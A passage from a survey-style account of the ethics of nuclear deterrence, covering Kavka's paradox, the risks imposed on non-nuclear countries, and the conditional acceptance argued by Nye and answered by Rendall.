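Kavka also argued that good and rational leaders could not form the intention to retaliate without first becoming worse people, because they would know they had decisive reasons not to do it. Bluffing might avoid this problem, and Parfit thought it morally better to merely appear willing to carry out a nuclear threat. But a government's bluff can leak, and the crews who would fire the missiles still have to be ready to obey.

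People who hold that some acts are always wrong can resist Kavka's conclusion by also forbidding intending such an act, deliberately making oneself less virtuous, or knowingly risking the act. The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but stressed that not every case of deterrence raises the paradox. Kavka too expected few real cases to meet all the paradox's conditions, since bluffing usually works.

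The argument shows that deterrence is not wrong merely because retaliation would be. However, it allows only a small risk of carrying out the threat, and that risk has added up over the decades that nuclear states have kept their threats in place. *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), a later book by Kavka, extends the argument to cases where nobody can calculate the expected results but the stakes are extremely large. This makes the argument easier to apply but does not help determine whether the risk is small.

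### People who never agreed to the risk

Nuclear war could kill people in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no part in the dispute. Gerald Dworkin (1985) argues in *Nuclear Intentions* that even someone who blamed every citizen of an aggressor state for its leaders' actions would have to count these people as noncombatants.

Lackey's later case against deterrence starts from such risks. In 1985 only a third of the world's people lived in states that practised it. Now that India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, the share is a little under half. Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea that it is fair to impose a risk on people who impose a similar one in return, as drivers do on each other. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot impose a similar risk on the nuclear states, which work hard to stop them from gaining the ability.

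Lackey also compares the size of the risks from driving and nuclear deterrence. If a nuclear winter killed 200 million people outside the United States, American drivers, at 20,000 deaths a year, would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Few people would expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe.

Defenders can reply that neutral countries benefit if deterrence prevents world wars, which have killed many people far from the countries that started them. This is a fair point, but neutral countries may benefit from deterrence without having consented to its risks. The objection also gives nuclear states that refuse to disarm a reason to keep fewer warheads and aim them away from cities, because less smoke would then reach other countries in a war.

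### Deterrence on conditions

Some moral thinkers accept deterrence only as a temporary arrangement. Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, recalls that the US Catholic bishops gave it a "strictly conditional acceptance" in the 1980s, as a step towards disarmament. The American political scientist Joseph Nye made a secular version of this argument in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He would allow nuclear weapons only for self-defence, and wanted governments to limit harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of war in the near term, rely less on the weapons over time, and never treat them as normal weapons.

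Nye thought that future generations would want liberty as well as life, so it could be right to run a small risk to protect both. Rendall replies that political institutions last for centuries at most, while the damage from a nuclear war could affect life on Earth for far longer. Nye also argued that war is not inevitable if the yearly risk keeps falling, for example by a fifth each year. Rendall considers this very optimistic, since the yearly risk would have to drop to about a tenth of its starting level within ten years.

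Governments that are enlarging their arsenals do not meet Nye's conditions. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that nuclear states have focused so much on preventing deliberate attack that their large, ready-to-fire forces now increase the danger of war by accident or mistake. A defence of deterrence that depends on reducing the danger therefore gives little support to current policy, though it could justify a smaller, safer force.

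Rendall, who rejects deterrence in principle, recommends much the same for now. Rendall argues that countries without nuclear weapons should never build them, but would have Russia and the United States keep about 200 warheads each, because they might race to rearm in a crisis if they disarmed completely.
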